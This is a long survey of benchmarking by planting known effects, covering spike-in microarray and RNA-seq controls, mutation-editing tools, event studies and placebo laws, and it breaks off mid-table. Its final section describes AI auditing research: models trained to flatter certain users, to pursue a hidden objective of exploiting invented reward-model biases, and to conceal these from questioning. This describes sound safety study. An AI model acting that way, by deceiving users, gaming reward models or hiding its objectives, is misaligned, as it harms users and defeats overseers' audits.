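Dabney and Storey (2006), in *A reanalysis of a published Affymetrix GeneChip control dataset*, argued that the data were at fault. The p-value of an unchanged gene should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and methods for estimating false discoveries depend on this. Dabney and Storey found that in the ten best-processed versions of the data, far too many of the genes that were supposed to be unchanged had small p-values, as if they had changed.

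Dabney and Storey attributed the problem to the way Choe and colleagues had prepared the samples. There was only one control mixture and one spike mixture, each measured on three chips. If an RNA was by accident slightly more concentrated in one mixture, the difference would appear on all three chips and look like a real effect in a statistical test. This is like measuring one patient three times before and after a treatment and analysing the results as if they came from three patients. Dabney and Storey simulated this design and got the same excess of small p-values. The excess disappeared with three independently prepared samples.

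Choe and colleagues replied that the simulation assumed far too much accidental variation. It set the correlation between the amounts of an RNA in the two mixtures at 0.85, but in their experiment it had to be close to 1. All the unchanged RNAs came from a single pool, which they had labelled before dividing it between the samples. Dividing the pool would randomly shift the amount of even a scarce RNA by roughly one part in 10,000. A pipetting error could be as large as 0.3%, but it would affect all the unchanged RNAs equally, so normalisation would remove it. They wrote that with realistic values, the simulated p-values came out as they should.

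While checking this, Choe and colleagues also found a mistake in their own method. They had used the supposedly unchanged genes to bring the chips to a common scale, including about 10,000 probe sets with no matching RNA. When they left out those probe sets, the p-values improved but were still wrong, by an amount that depended on the signal's brightness.

In *Putative null distributions corresponding to tests of differential expression*, Gaile and Miecznikowski (2007) found the same fault in all 152 processed versions of the data. They agreed with Dabney and Storey that nobody should use the data set to judge methods for estimating false discoveries. But they attributed the bad p-values to processing that had failed to remove systematic differences between the chips. Choe and colleagues had used Gaile and Miecznikowski's analysis in the reply, so the two were not entirely outsiders.

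### Two kinds of unchanged genes

In *Feature-level exploration of a published Affymetrix GeneChip control dataset*, Irizarry, Cope and Wu (2006) learned more about the source of the problem by examining the raw signals. Genes with equal amounts of RNA in both samples appeared to have decreased relative to genes with no RNA in either. The answer key listed both groups as unchanged, but a method that flagged one of these genes had responded to a real difference in the signals. Irizarry, Cope and Wu found no similar pattern in any of 100 random pairs of chips from a public archive.

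*Estimation and correction of non-specific binding in a large-scale spike-in experiment* (Schuster, Blanc and colleagues, 2007) traced the difference to stray binding. The spike sample contained more labelled RNA in total, because every change was an increase. Choe and colleagues had equalised the total by adding unlabelled RNA to the control sample, but the scanner could not detect it. The probes for absent genes therefore bound more stray labelled RNA on the spike chips and looked brighter.

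Irizarry and colleagues also criticised the design. The concentrations were unrealistically high, and the RNAs that changed were on average about three times as bright as those that didn't, so a method could partly distinguish them by brightness. About 10% of the genes changed, all in the same direction, whereas many normalisation methods assume that few genes change or that increases and decreases balance. In the working-paper version, *Feature-Level Exploration of the Choe et al. Affymetrix GeneChip Control Dataset*, they concluded that nobody should use the data set to assess processing methods. In the published version, they were milder and called the experiment a worthy contribution.

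Choe and colleagues accepted that the data broke these assumptions but questioned whether ordinary data satisfy them. This is hard to check because nobody knows which genes changed in a real experiment. If testers only use data with few, balanced changes, methods that assume such changes will always do well. This is a good objection, and comparisons between different tissues probably do break the assumptions. But the answer key was still faulty, because a method that works properly should find no change in the genes listed as unchanged.

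*A comprehensive re-analysis of the Golden Spike data* (Pearson, 2008) shows how misleading the faulty key could be. Several teams had used the data set to compare methods and reached contradictory rankings. In one comparison, a method called DFW seemed best at finding the RNAs with a 1.2-fold increase. Pearson repeated the test separately for increases and decreases and found that the apparently successful methods were mostly reporting these RNAs as decreased, which the original scoring had counted as correct. A 1.2-fold increase was too small to lift the RNAs above the absent genes, which made up most of the comparison group.

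When Pearson counted only the RNAs with equal concentrations as unchanged, the methods did barely better than guessing at this task. Pearson recommended this scoring but still considered the data set useful, mainly for spotting combinations of methods that do particularly badly.

### The redesigned experiment

Halfon, one of the original team, then took part in a new experiment meant to answer the criticisms, described in *Preferred analysis methods for Affymetrix GeneChips. II* (Zhu, Miecznikowski and Halfon, 2010). The experiment used 18 chips and 5,749 RNAs, of which 1,146 were more concentrated in condition A than in condition B and 947 were less concentrated. The total amount of labelled RNA was the same in both conditions, and the signals were about as bright as in ordinary experiments. The researchers prepared three independent samples per condition and put each on three chips. They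 called the result the Platinum Spike data set and tried 41,423 combinations of methods on it.

The best combinations were not the ones that had won on the Golden Spike data:

| | Golden Spike | Platinum Spike |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the inserted changes | All increases | Increases and decreases, roughly balanced |
| Normalising all chips together | Harmful | Best option |
| Mismatch probes | Better to use them | Better to ignore them |
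| Sorting genes by fold change alone | Less effective than a test that models the noise | Among the best options |

Most of this follows from the design. If one sample contains more labelled RNA, forcing all the chips to the same overall brightness erases part of the true difference. If the totals are equal, using all the chips gives a better estimate of the common scale. Zhu and colleagues ran the old methods on the new data and the new methods on the old data, and confirmed that the change in ranking came from the data, not from newer software. They suggest there may be no single best method for all microarray experiments.

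The commonly used programs, with their default settings, found 84–87% of the changed genes at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The chip had about 17,000 unchanged probe sets, so that rate means roughly 850 false alarms alongside some 1,650 correct detections.

The p-values of the unchanged genes were still not uniform, despite the balanced design and the independent samples. A standard estimate of the false discovery rate was too low in four of the five combinations where Zhu and colleagues could test it at the 5% level. The Latin-square data have the same fault. Fodor, Tickle and Richardson (2007) tried to correct it in *Towards the uniform distribution of null P values on Affymetrix microarrays* by estimating p-values from the scores of the whole chip. Dabney and Storey were therefore right that the p-values were invalid, but probably wrong that the single pair of mixtures was the main reason.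 The new experiment doesn't settle this completely, because Zhu and colleagues also analysed nine chips from three samples as if they were nine independent measurements. They did first measure the variation between samples and found that it was small.

Researchers kept using both data sets. *Variation-preserving normalization unveils blind spots in gene expression profiling*, for example, tests new normalisation methods on both and includes the Golden Spike data because so many genes change in one direction.

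### ERCC controls in RNA sequencing

RNA sequencing has largely replaced microarrays. The laboratory converts RNA into a library of DNA fragments, and a machine reads millions of them. Software then counts the reads from each gene. The usual spike-ins are 92 synthetic RNAs from the External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC), a group of laboratories and companies hosted by NIST, the US standards institute. The concentrations of these RNAs span about a millionfold range.

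The 92 RNAs come in two ready-made mixes and are divided into four groups of 23. The ratio of an RNA's concentration in the first mix to that in the second is 4 in one group, 1 in another, and 0.67 and 0.5 in the remaining two. A laboratory adds one mix to each of two samples and checks whether the analysis recovers these ratios. The group with a ratio of 1 shows how often the analysis reports a change where there is none.

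Many researchers have also used the ERCC controls for normalisation, which is a more demanding use. Ordinary normalisation hides changes that affect nearly all genes at once. *Revisiting Global Gene Expression Analysis* (Lovén, Orlando and colleagues, 2012) discusses cells with high levels of the protein c-Myc, which can contain two to three times as much RNA as other cells. Scaling both samples to the same total removes most of that difference. If the laboratory adds the same amount of spike-in RNA per cell, it can scale the samples to the spike-ins instead, and the difference stays visible.

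But any error in the spike-ins then affects every gene. If one sample accidentally receives 10% too much of the mix, all of its genes appear about 9% less active. In a test of a method, the same mistake would only make the method's score inaccurate.

Risso, Ngai and colleagues (2014), in *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples*, found that the ERCC controls were not reliable enough for normalization. The share of reads from the controls varied considerably between libraries where it should have been the same. Technical effects also influenced the controls and the ordinary genes differently, so a correction that fitted one did not fit the other. Synthetic RNAs differ from natural ones in several ways. For example, their tails are much shorter, and many protocols use the tail to pull RNA out of the sample. Laboratory medicine calls a control material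 commutable if measurement procedures respond to it as they do to real samples, and the ERCC controls lacked this property.

Risso and colleagues kept the controls but proposed a method that looks for patterns of unwanted variation shared by many of them, instead of relying on their total as a reference. The problem is also less serious in some settings. For *Assessing the reliability of spike-in normalization for analyses of single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2017), Lun, Calero-Nieto and colleagues added two different sets of spike-ins to individual cells. Variation in the amounts added and differences in behaviour between the two sets contributed little to the total noise. In their setting, spike-in normalisation was reliable enough for routine use. However, both sets consist of synthetic RNA, and comparing them can't reveal a fault they share.

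The same disagreement has now reached the study of chromatin, which is DNA and the proteins that package it. To find where a protein or a chemical mark sits on the genome, researchers use an antibody to pull out the pieces of chromatin that carry it, then sequence them. If a drug removes the mark everywhere, ordinary normalisation hides the loss. Researchers therefore add a fixed amount of chromatin from another species, often fruit flies, and scale the human reads to the fly reads. Patel, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *The Wild West of spike-in normalization*, warn that laboratories often depart from the protocols or omit basic quality checks, which can lead to wrong biological conclusions. The correction usually multiplies the signal across the whole genome by a single number, so an error in that number can make a global change appear or disappear in the results.

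### Editing mutations into sequencing data

Researchers can also leave the sample alone and edit the data file. BAMSurgeon, a program that Ewing, Houlahan and colleagues (2015) describe in *Combining tumor genome simulation with crowdsourcing to benchmark somatic single-nucleotide-variant detection*, tests software that looks for mutations in tumours. Such software compares a patient's tumour with the same patient's healthy tissue. For a mutation of a single letter, the procedure works like this:

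1. Take the reads from one deeply sequenced genome and divide them at random into two halves. One half plays the healthy tissue and the other will become the tumour.
2. Choose a position in the genome and the share of reads that should carry the mutation. If 40% of the tumour cells have it on one of their two copies of the chromosome, the share is 20%.
3. Change the letter at that position in 20% of the reads that cover it, leaving the rest of each read and its recorded errors as they were.
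4. Align the edited reads to the genome again, because a changed letter can affect where the software places them, and put them back into the file.
5. Run the mutation-finding programs on the two halves and compare their output with the list of edits.

Both halves come from the same DNA, so any other mutation a program reports is a false alarm. Ewing and colleagues made three artificial tumours this way and opened them to outside teams, who submitted 248 analyses. On all three tumours, combining several programs gave better results than the best single program.

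Physical and digital insertion test different parts of the process that turns a sample into a result. In their rat study, Gadbury and colleagues inserted effects even later in that process, into finished expression values.

| What the tester inserts | Labelling or library preparation | Chip or sequencer | Processing of raw signals or reads | Final statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled RNA (ERCC) | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
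| Labelled RNA (Golden Spike) | Skipped | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Edited letters in reads (BAMSurgeon) | Skipped | Skipped | Partly tested | Tested |
| Changed expression values (rat study) | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped | Tested |

Even the first row usually leaves out the extraction of RNA from the tissue, because laboratories often add the controls afterwards. Some laboratories add different controls at different steps to locate a fault. *Exploring the use of internal and external controls for assessing microarray technical performance* describes adding one set of RNAs before labelling and another, already labelled, just before the sample goes onto the chip. If only the first set looks wrong, the labelling probably failed.

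BAMSurgeon keeps the real errors in the carrier's reads, but the mutations it inserts have never been through a sequencer. Few usable reads may carry a real mutation if the chemistry copies that stretch of DNA poorly or the alignment software cannot place the fragments. BAMSurgeon can only edit reads that have already been placed, so an inserted mutation may be easier to find than a real one. Researchers who implant artificial signals into data on gut bacteria face a similar problem.

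Digital insertion, however, takes little effort, and a tester can produce hundreds of versions of the same tumour knowing exactly which letters were changed. Choe and colleagues could only estimate that fewer than 3% of their DNA clones were mislabelled. About 15% of the RNAs they had added did not show up reliably on the chips, and they could not tell whether the RNA had failed to form, the probes had failed to respond or the software had missed a faint signal.

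## Econometrics: placebo laws, injected returns and empirical Monte Carlo studies

Economists cannot add an effect of known size to a real labour market, so they add it to data that have already been collected, much as BAMSurgeon edits existing sequencing reads. Often the effect they choose is zero. The researcher invents a law that no state passed, or a training course that nobody attended, and checks whether a method reports an effect.

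### Returns added to share prices

An event study measures how much a certain kind of news, such as a takeover bid, moves share prices. The researcher collects companies that had such news, predicts what each share would have returned that day without it, and subtracts the prediction from the actual return to get the excess return. If the average excess return across the companies is too large to be due to chance, the researcher concludes that the news affected prices. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, counted 565 papers with event studies published in five finance journals between 1974 and 2000.

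Stephen Brown and Jerold Warner tested these methods on monthly returns in 1980. Brown and Warner (1985), in *Using Daily Stock Returns*, did the same with daily returns:

1. Draw 50 US shares at random and give each a random date between July 1962 and December 1979, on which nothing in particular needs to have happened.
2. Use up to 239 earlier trading days to learn how each share normally behaves. The simplest method predicts that the share will earn its past average. Another predicts that it will earn whatever the whole market earned that day. A third, the market model, fits a line that relates the share's returns to the market's.
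3. Add a constant to each share's real return on its date. Adding 0.01 simulates news that raises the price by 1%.
4. Divide the average excess return by its standard error, and flag an effect if the ratio is above 1.645. Chance alone should produce such a ratio 5% of the time.
5. Repeat with 250 samples of 50 shares.

The table shows how often each method flagged an effect.

| Prediction | Nothing added | 0.5% added | 1% added | 2% added |
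|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share's past average | 6.4% | 25.2% | 75.6% | 99.6% |
| Market's return that day | 4.8% | 26.0% | 79.6% | 99.6% |
| Market model | 4.4% | 27.2% | 80.4% | 99.6% |

The first column of percentages gives false-alarm rates. With 250 samples, a sound test should have a rate between 2% and 8%, and all three do. The other columns give sensitivities, which hardly differ between the methods.

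Adding a constant to every share's return shifts the ratio in step 4, so a tester can roughly calculate the detection rates in advance. The average excess return of 50 shares had a standard deviation of about 0.38%. An added 1% is 2.6 times that, which implies a detection rate of 84%, compared with the 80.4% that Brown and Warner counted. For 0.5%, the same calculation gives 37%, and they counted 27%. Using real returns matters most for measuring the false-alarm rate, because daily returns have many more extreme values than a normal distribution, and before this test nobody could be sure that methods assuming normality would give the right rate.

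Sensitivity fell sharply when the date was uncertain. When Brown and Warner added 1% on one random day in an 11-day window and tested the whole window, the market model detected the effect in 13.2% of samples. Sensitivity also depended on which shares received the added return. In samples of 20 shares, the same method detected an added 1% in 64% of samples from the New York Stock Exchange but in only 29% of samples from the American Stock Exchange, where prices fluctuated more. According to Kothari and Warner, the average share fluctuated about twice as much in 1990–2002 as in Brown and Warner's data, so the detection rates in the table are too high for later studies.

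The tests did worse when all 50 shares had the same event date, as they would if the event were a new regulation. Shares tend to rise and fall together, so 50 returns from one day contain much less information than 50 returns from different days. With the simplest prediction and a standard error that treated the shares as independent, the false-alarm rate was 25.2%. With the market model it was 8.0%, because that model removes most of the common movement.

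Event studies that follow shares for years are much less reliable. Kothari and Warner (1997), in *Measuring long-horizon security price performance*, found that tests designed to give false alarms 5% of the time sometimes gave them more than 30% of the time. One reason is that small errors in predicted returns add up. A typical share earns about 0.05% a day. An error of half that is negligible next to a 1% jump, but over 250 trading days it grows to about 6%.

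Tests are also less sensitive when an effect is spread over a longer period. Kothari and Warner calculated that, for shares of average volatility, a sample of six companies is enough to detect a 10% effect that occurs on one known day. If the same 10% is spread over six months, a test with 200 companies detects it only 65% of the time.

### Laws that no state passed

Economists often study a law by comparing states that passed it with states that did not. If wages rise by 5% in the first group and by 3% in the second, they attribute the difference of 2 percentage points to the law. This method is called difference-in-differences, and it usually takes the form of a regression:

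wage = state effect + year effect + b × (1 if the law is in force, otherwise 0) + error

The state effect absorbs permanent differences between states and the year effect absorbs nationwide changes, which leaves b as the effect of the law.

In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) tested differences-in-differences on the wages of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999. They picked a year between 1985 and 1995 and 25 of the 50 states at random, and pretended that those states had passed a law that year. They then estimated the law's effect and counted it as significant if it was more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold. They repeated this at least 200 times with new placebo laws. A sound method should find a significant effect about 5% of the time.

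The regression found a false effect 67.5% of the time when run on individual women's wages. Economists already knew about part of the problem. Women in the same state and year share a local economy, so 500 of them are not 500 independent observations. Bertrand and colleagues removed this part by averaging the wages in each state and year, which left 1,050 numbers, but the regression still found a false effect about 44% of the time. The typical false effect was a wage change of about 2%, which an economist would consider a respectable finding.

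In this first version, the laws changed from round to round but the wages did not. Even a sound test might therefore not have given exactly 5%. Bertrand and colleagues also ran a version in which they drew a new set of 50 states with replacement in each round, keeping each state's 21-year history intact, and the rate was 49%.

The cause is serial correlation, which means that a state with unusually high wages one year probably has unusually high wages the next. After Bertrand and colleagues removed the state and year effects, the correlation was 0.51 between wages one year apart and still 0.33 between wages three years apart. The usual formula for the standard error treats 21 years of wages as 21 separate pieces of evidence. But a law that takes effect and stays in force divides each state's history into an earlier and a later block, and slow drifts in wages often make the two blocks differ.

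Several variations support this explanation. The false-alarm rate fell to 5% when the placebo laws switched on and off at random from year to year. It was 26.5% when Bertrand and colleagues replaced wages with hours worked, which have a serial correlation of only 0.15, and 7.8% when they used 5 years of data instead of 21. The number of states made little difference.

Real wages could reflect the effects of real laws, so some of the alarms might not have been false. Bertrand and colleagues therefore repeated the test on artificial wages with no trends or effects of laws. The false-alarm rate was 37% when 80% of each year's deviation carried into the next year, and 5.3% when none did.

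Many published findings were open to this error. Bertrand and colleagues found 92 papers that used difference-in-differences, published in six journals between 1990 and 2000. Serial correlation was a potential problem in 65 of them, and only five tried to correct for it.

### Remedies and their cost

Four of those five papers assumed that each year's deviation is a fixed fraction of the previous year's plus fresh noise, estimated the fraction, and adjusted the standard error. This correction only reduced the false-alarm rate on the placebo laws from 49% to 24%. The estimated fraction is too low when there are few years of data, and real wages do not follow such a simple pattern.

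Other remedies worked better. Block bootstrapping repeatedly draws whole states with replacement to see how much the result varies. Averaging reduces each state's data to one number from before the law and one from after it. Another remedy estimates the correlations between years from the data, assuming they are the same in every state. Clustering by state uses a standard error formula that allows any pattern of correlation within a state.

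Bertrand and colleagues also measured sensitivity by raising wages in the data by about 2% wherever a placebo law was in force. The first two columns of numbers come from data with 50 states.

| Method | False alarms | Detects a 2% effect | False alarms with 10 states | False alarms with 6 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 49% | 66% | 44% | 38% |
| Block bootstrap | 6.5% | 26% | 23% | 44% |
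| Averages before and after | 5.3% | 16% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| Same correlations in every state | 5.5% | 24% | 11% | 15% |
| Clustering by state | 6.3% | 27% | 8.0% | 12% |

The uncorrected method's 66% detection rate is no advantage, since it also reports an effect in 49% of cases where there is none. The remedies' low sensitivity is mostly due to the data. In the artificial wages with 80% carry-over, even a test that used the exact correlations detected a 2% effect only 32.5% of the time. Averaging before and after the law is the most reliable method for a small number of states, but also the weakest. With ten states, it detects a real 2% effect in 6.5% of cases, barely more often than it reports an effect that isn't there.

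In an earlier working paper, Bertrand and colleagues also suggested estimating the effects of many invented "placebo" laws and checking whether the estimate for the real law is unusual among them. This worked well however small the sample was. Drug-safety researchers calibrate their methods similarly, using drugs believed not to cause the outcome.

Placebo laws test the standard error, but they don't test for the bias that can arise because real legislatures don't act at random. A state may, for example, pass a law because its wages are already falling. Bertrand and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside.

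### Treatments that nobody received

In 2013, Martin Huber, Michael Lechner and Conny Wunsch applied the placebo idea to individual people, using German administrative records. They called the result an empirical Monte Carlo study. "Monte Carlo" is a common name for simulation by repeated random draws, and "empirical" refers to the real carrier. They wanted to compare methods of adjusting for covariates, such as weighting and matching. Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2018), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, describe the procedure:

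1. Use the whole data set to estimate how a person's covariates predict treatment.
2. Set aside everybody who was treated. Draw people with replacement from the untreated, each with his or her real covariates and real outcome.
3. Give each person a score, π + λ × (prediction from step 1) + random noise, and call the person treated if the score is above zero. The number π controls how many people receive the placebo treatment. The number λ controls how strongly it depends on the covariates, and λ = 1 copies the original data.
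4. Run every method. The correct answer is zero, because nobody in the sample received anything.
5. Repeat many times and compare the errors.

Unlike Franklin's original method, this design keeps the real outcomes and invents the treatments, so none of the methods being tested can benefit from resembling a formula used to generate the outcomes. However, the researcher discards all the data on the outcomes of treated people.

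In a different design from 2014, Matias Busso, John DiNardo and Justin McCrary fitted a probability distribution to each variable, such as a log-normal distribution to earnings, and drew artificial people from these distributions. Advani and colleagues call this design "structured". The correct answer follows from the fitted formulas and need not be zero.

Both teams suggested that such a study could help a researcher choose a method for the data set it was built on. Huber, Lechner and Wunsch wrote that their design is "valid in at least one relevant environment". Advani and colleagues found that this claim holds only under restrictive conditions.

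In an empirical Monte Carlo study, researchers judge a method by its mean squared error, which is its squared bias plus its variance. Suppose, using invented figures, that on the real data weighting has no bias and a standard error of $500, while regression has a bias of $400 and a standard error of $350. The mean squared errors are 250,000 for weighting and 282,500 for regression, so weighting is slightly better. If the simulation fails to reproduce the bias of regression, the mean squared error of regression there is only 122,500, and the researcher wrongly picks regression. To be sure of choosing correctly, the researcher needs a simulation that reproduces the bias of every method and puts their variances in the right order.

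The placebo design can easily fail to do this. A training course may help some people a great deal and others not at all, so that earnings vary more among trainees than among other people. Placebo trainees all come from the untreated group, so their earnings vary no more than anyone else's. The placebo design then makes regression look more precise, relative to weighting, than it is.

Advani and colleagues simulated such a case with artificial data. The placebo design identified the better of two methods in 1.9% of 1,000 data sets and the structured design in 3.0%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. When outcomes varied equally in both groups, the figures were 97.6% and 100%.

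In another example, covariates such as education affected the outcomes of treated and untreated people differently, which biases a simple regression. Placebo data remove this difference as well. The placebo design chose correctly 2.3% of the time and the structured design 0.2%. Advani and colleagues built both examples to make the designs fail, so these percentages show only that the designs can fail almost every time. A structured design with better formulas would have avoided this failure.

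### An experiment with a known answer

To find out what happens with real data, Advani and colleagues used the field's best-known case where they knew the correct answer without inserting anything, the National Supported Work programme. In the mid-1970s, it gave work experience to disadvantaged people at 15 places in the United States, and a lottery decided which eligible applicants could take part. Comparing the winners' later earnings with the losers' therefore gives a trustworthy estimate of the programme's effect.

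In 1986, Robert LaLonde set aside the experiment's control group, the people who had lost the lottery, and replaced them with people from two national surveys. He then applied the methods economists use when they have no experiment. Very few of the results came close to the experiment's estimate.

The data were nearly lost. Imbens and Xu (2024) recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba recovered the male participants' records from old tapes after finding a machine that could still read them. Their project had begun in a graduate class in 1996.

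Advani and colleagues took 185 men who had been in the programme and 7,660 men from one of LaLonde's surveys, and treated them as a complete population. They drew 1,000 samples of 100 participants and 1,900 others, applied seven methods to each sample, and measured how well each method actually performed by comparing its results with the experimental answer, a $1,794 rise in earnings. They then ran both kinds of empirical Monte Carlo study on every sample, with 1,000 repetitions each, to see which method a researcher with only that sample would have chosen.

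They repeated the test twice to answer possible objections. The experimental answer is an estimate and could be wrong, so in the second test they replaced the participants with 142 men who had lost the lottery. These men had applied in the same way but received nothing, so the correct answer was exactly zero. For the third test, they built a population in which treatment depended only on recorded covariates and chance, as all seven methods assume.

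The table shows how much worse, on average, the chosen method was than the best of the seven. For comparison, it includes choosing a method at random and an ordinary bootstrap, which redraws the sample with replacement and reruns the methods. The bias figures are approximate, converted here from percentages into dollars.

| Test | Measure | Placebo | Structured | Bootstrap | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
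| Participants | Extra bias | $490 | $600 | $160 | $190 |
| | Extra mean squared error | 18% | 16% | 8% | 142% |
| Lottery losers | Extra bias | $290 | $400 | $100 | $180 |
| | Extra mean squared error | 23% | 32% | 17% | 94% |
| Constructed population | Extra bias | $400 | $460 | $660 | $350 |
| | Extra mean squared error | 260% | 90% | 276% | 683% |

In all three tests, a researcher looking for the least biased method would have done better to pick one at random. Advani and colleagues write that in the first test the chosen method was on average 30–37 times worse than the best. The ratio is large partly because the best method happened to be off by only $16, but the extra bias of $490 to $600 is still about 30% of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

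The designs did much better on mean squared error. They reproduce the variances fairly well, and most of the error in the first test was variance. The bootstrap did even better in the first two tests and involves fewer decisions, but the structured design clearly beat it in the third.

These results refute the idea that an empirical Monte Carlo study can be relied on to pick the right method for the data set it is built on. They come from one training programme, seven methods and one list of covariates, so they do not show how often such studies mislead. Advani and colleagues recommend applying several methods and looking at the range of estimates. They think simulations are more useful for finding out what makes a method fail, by varying things like the sample size, as Huber, Lechner and Wunsch did. They mention synth-validation, a related procedure from 2017, as a possible alternative but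 say it needs more testing.

### Simulators that learn from the data

Athey, Imbens and colleagues (2019), in *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations*, propose using neural networks to generate simulated data. One network produces artificial records while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and training continues until the artificial records closely resemble the originals. The main purpose is to make comparisons between methods more credible. Researchers who invent a method usually also choose the simulations that test it, and they can report only the ones in which it does well. Fitting the simulator to an existing data set leaves them fewer choices in designing the test.

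Such a simulator could also fix the faults that Advani and colleagues found in the placebo design. If it is trained on the outcomes of people who were actually treated, it can reproduce the greater variation in those outcomes and the different way covariates affect them. But no data set contains the same person's outcome both with and without the treatment, so the simulator has to generate the missing outcome, and the "true" effect in the simulated data depends on what it generates.

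Karim accepts that these simulators can combine realism with overlap between treated and untreated people. But the trained network, rather than the source data, then determines both the correct answer and the difficulty of the test. Greater realism limits how far the simulator's true effect can differ from the real one, but this limit is inversely proportional to the smallest probability of either treatment, so it is weak when some people almost never receive the treatment. At the catheter cohort's lowest estimated probability, 0.003, the limit is about 17 times looser than at Karim's minimum of 0.05.

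Athey and colleagues offer a good answer to the suspicion that researchers choose favourable tests, but a simulator's resemblance to the data does not justify trusting its ranking of methods. Two simulators could produce nearly the same average effect and still differ in the details that make one method's errors larger than another's.

### What a real effect adds

In an empirical Monte Carlo study, a computer assigns treatment using recorded covariates and chance. Real people join a training programme for reasons that may not be recorded, such as how badly they want to work. Adjusting for recorded covariates cannot fully remove the resulting differences, and the simulation cannot reveal this problem because its assignment rule excludes unrecorded reasons.

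In LaLonde's data, even the best of the seven methods had a bias of $954 among the lottery losers, for whom the true effect was zero. The best method's bias was $68 in the constructed population, where Advani and colleagues had made sure that only covariates and chance mattered. Unrecorded differences may not explain the whole gap, because the two populations also differ in other ways. But Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd had already questioned in 2005 whether the recorded covariates were sufficient, especially for the group that included these lottery losers.

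A real programme also affects different people differently, without anyone having to write a formula for it.

On the other hand, nobody can change the size of a real effect to see when a method starts to miss it. Brown and Warner could inject returns of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, but LaLonde had only one programme. The experiment also gives only an average effect, with its own sampling error, and how accurate a method looks can depend heavily on which people from the experiment the tester uses. The best method was off by $16 for the participants and by $954 for the lottery losers, even though the comparison men came from the same survey.

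Imbens and Xu are therefore less negative than LaLonde about whether methods without an experiment can reproduce experimental results. Their answer is that "sometimes they can", and that researchers now have better tools for judging when this is likely.

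## AI audits: training a hidden objective into a model

Brown and Warner could plant an effect simply by adding 1% to a share's return. Researchers have to train a flaw into a language model with thousands of examples, because nobody knows which of the model's billions of numbers produce which behaviour. They then have to find out what the training actually did.

### How to plant a behaviour

AuditBench follows the five steps from section 1, but the second step, inserting the effect, takes two rounds of training. The researchers describe a behaviour in a sentence, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else. They fine-tune a copy of Llama to behave that way while it plays PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a fictional company, and then train it again to not admit the behaviour, so in the third step they check both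 how often the copy shows the behaviour and how often it still admits it. In the fifth step, another language model compares the auditor's guesses with the description.

One of the two main ways researchers plant a behaviour is transcript distillation, in which they fine-tune the model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. For each AuditBench behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues instructed a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to act as PRISM-4 with that behaviour, and had another Claude model draw it out in conversation. They mixed the resulting 3,000 demonstrations with 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the fine-tuned model would behave normally the rest of the time.

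In synthetic document fine-tuning, the training text describes the behaviour without demonstrating it. A language model wrote a story in which researchers discover the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4, and a second language model used the story to write 40,000 documents. After training on them, Llama behaves as the documents describe whenever its instructions identify it as PRISM-4.

Training against confessions has no counterpart in the other fields, because nobody can question a gene or a share price. Without this training, many of the models state their hidden behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected confessions with an automated interrogator and had a language model rewrite them without the revealing parts. They trained some models only on the rewritten responses and others with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also trains the model away from the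 original confessions. In March 2026, before they retrained some of the models, they reported that models trained on documents at first confessed in about 51% of tests and models trained on transcripts in about 9%. KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

Training does not always plant a behaviour equally well. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran a test with AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, and kept only seven that clearly showed their planted behaviour.

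### An objective with 52 symptoms

A behaviour such as flattery is fairly easy to demonstrate, but a hidden objective is harder to plant because it should also produce behaviours that never occurred in training.

The best-known attempt to train a hidden objective into a model builds on how developers train chat models. People rate a sample of responses, and a second AI, the reward model, learns to imitate their ratings. Developers then train the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chat model can learn to exploit them in ways that make its responses worse for users.

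In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an extreme form of this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The objective was to produce whatever reward models supposedly rate highly, even when users would not want it. The researchers made up an Oxford study describing 52 biases in reward models, including higher ratings for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and lower ratings for advice to see a doctor.

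They generated 522,670 documents about the imaginary study, including news articles, company memos and abstracts of follow-up papers, and trained the model on them. On multiple-choice questions about the biases, the model then gave the correct answers an average probability of 90%, up from 42%. However, its behaviour had hardly changed at this stage.

Next, they fine-tuned the model on about 74,000 responses, many of which exploited the biases. They also used reinforcement learning, in which a simulated reward model with the same biases scored the model's own responses. Both stages covered only 47 of the 52 biases. The other five tested whether the researchers had planted an objective or just 47 separate habits. During fine-tuning, the model's rate of exploiting the 47 biases rose from 21% to 33% of the cases where they applied, and its rate for the five held-out biases rose from 20% to 34%.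 When the researchers skipped the documents, the model generalised much less to the held-out biases.

In another check, the researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new bias, and asked about a different article. The trained model often adopted the new bias in its answer. It did so more when the article reporting the bias attributed it to reward models than to other evaluators, such as academic reviewers, so the model had not just become more suggestible.

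To make the model conceal the objective, the researchers included a bias against responses that blame a model's behaviour on faulty training. They also added hostile questioning to the reinforcement learning.

### Four blind teams

The auditors knew only that the model might behave in concerning ways. Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, much as an AI company's own auditors would. The data included 4.5 million text sequences, of which one in 10,000 came from the invented documents. The fourth team, all researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send the model messages and read its responses.

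All the teams were to investigate freely at first. Marks and colleagues would then show the teams one strange habit of the model, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and ask what caused it and what other behaviours had the same cause. To pass, a team had to attribute the habit to exploiting reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of the 52 biases. The table shows how many hours passed before a team discovered that the model had information about these biases, after which the full list was easy to find.

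| Team | Access | How it found the biases | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
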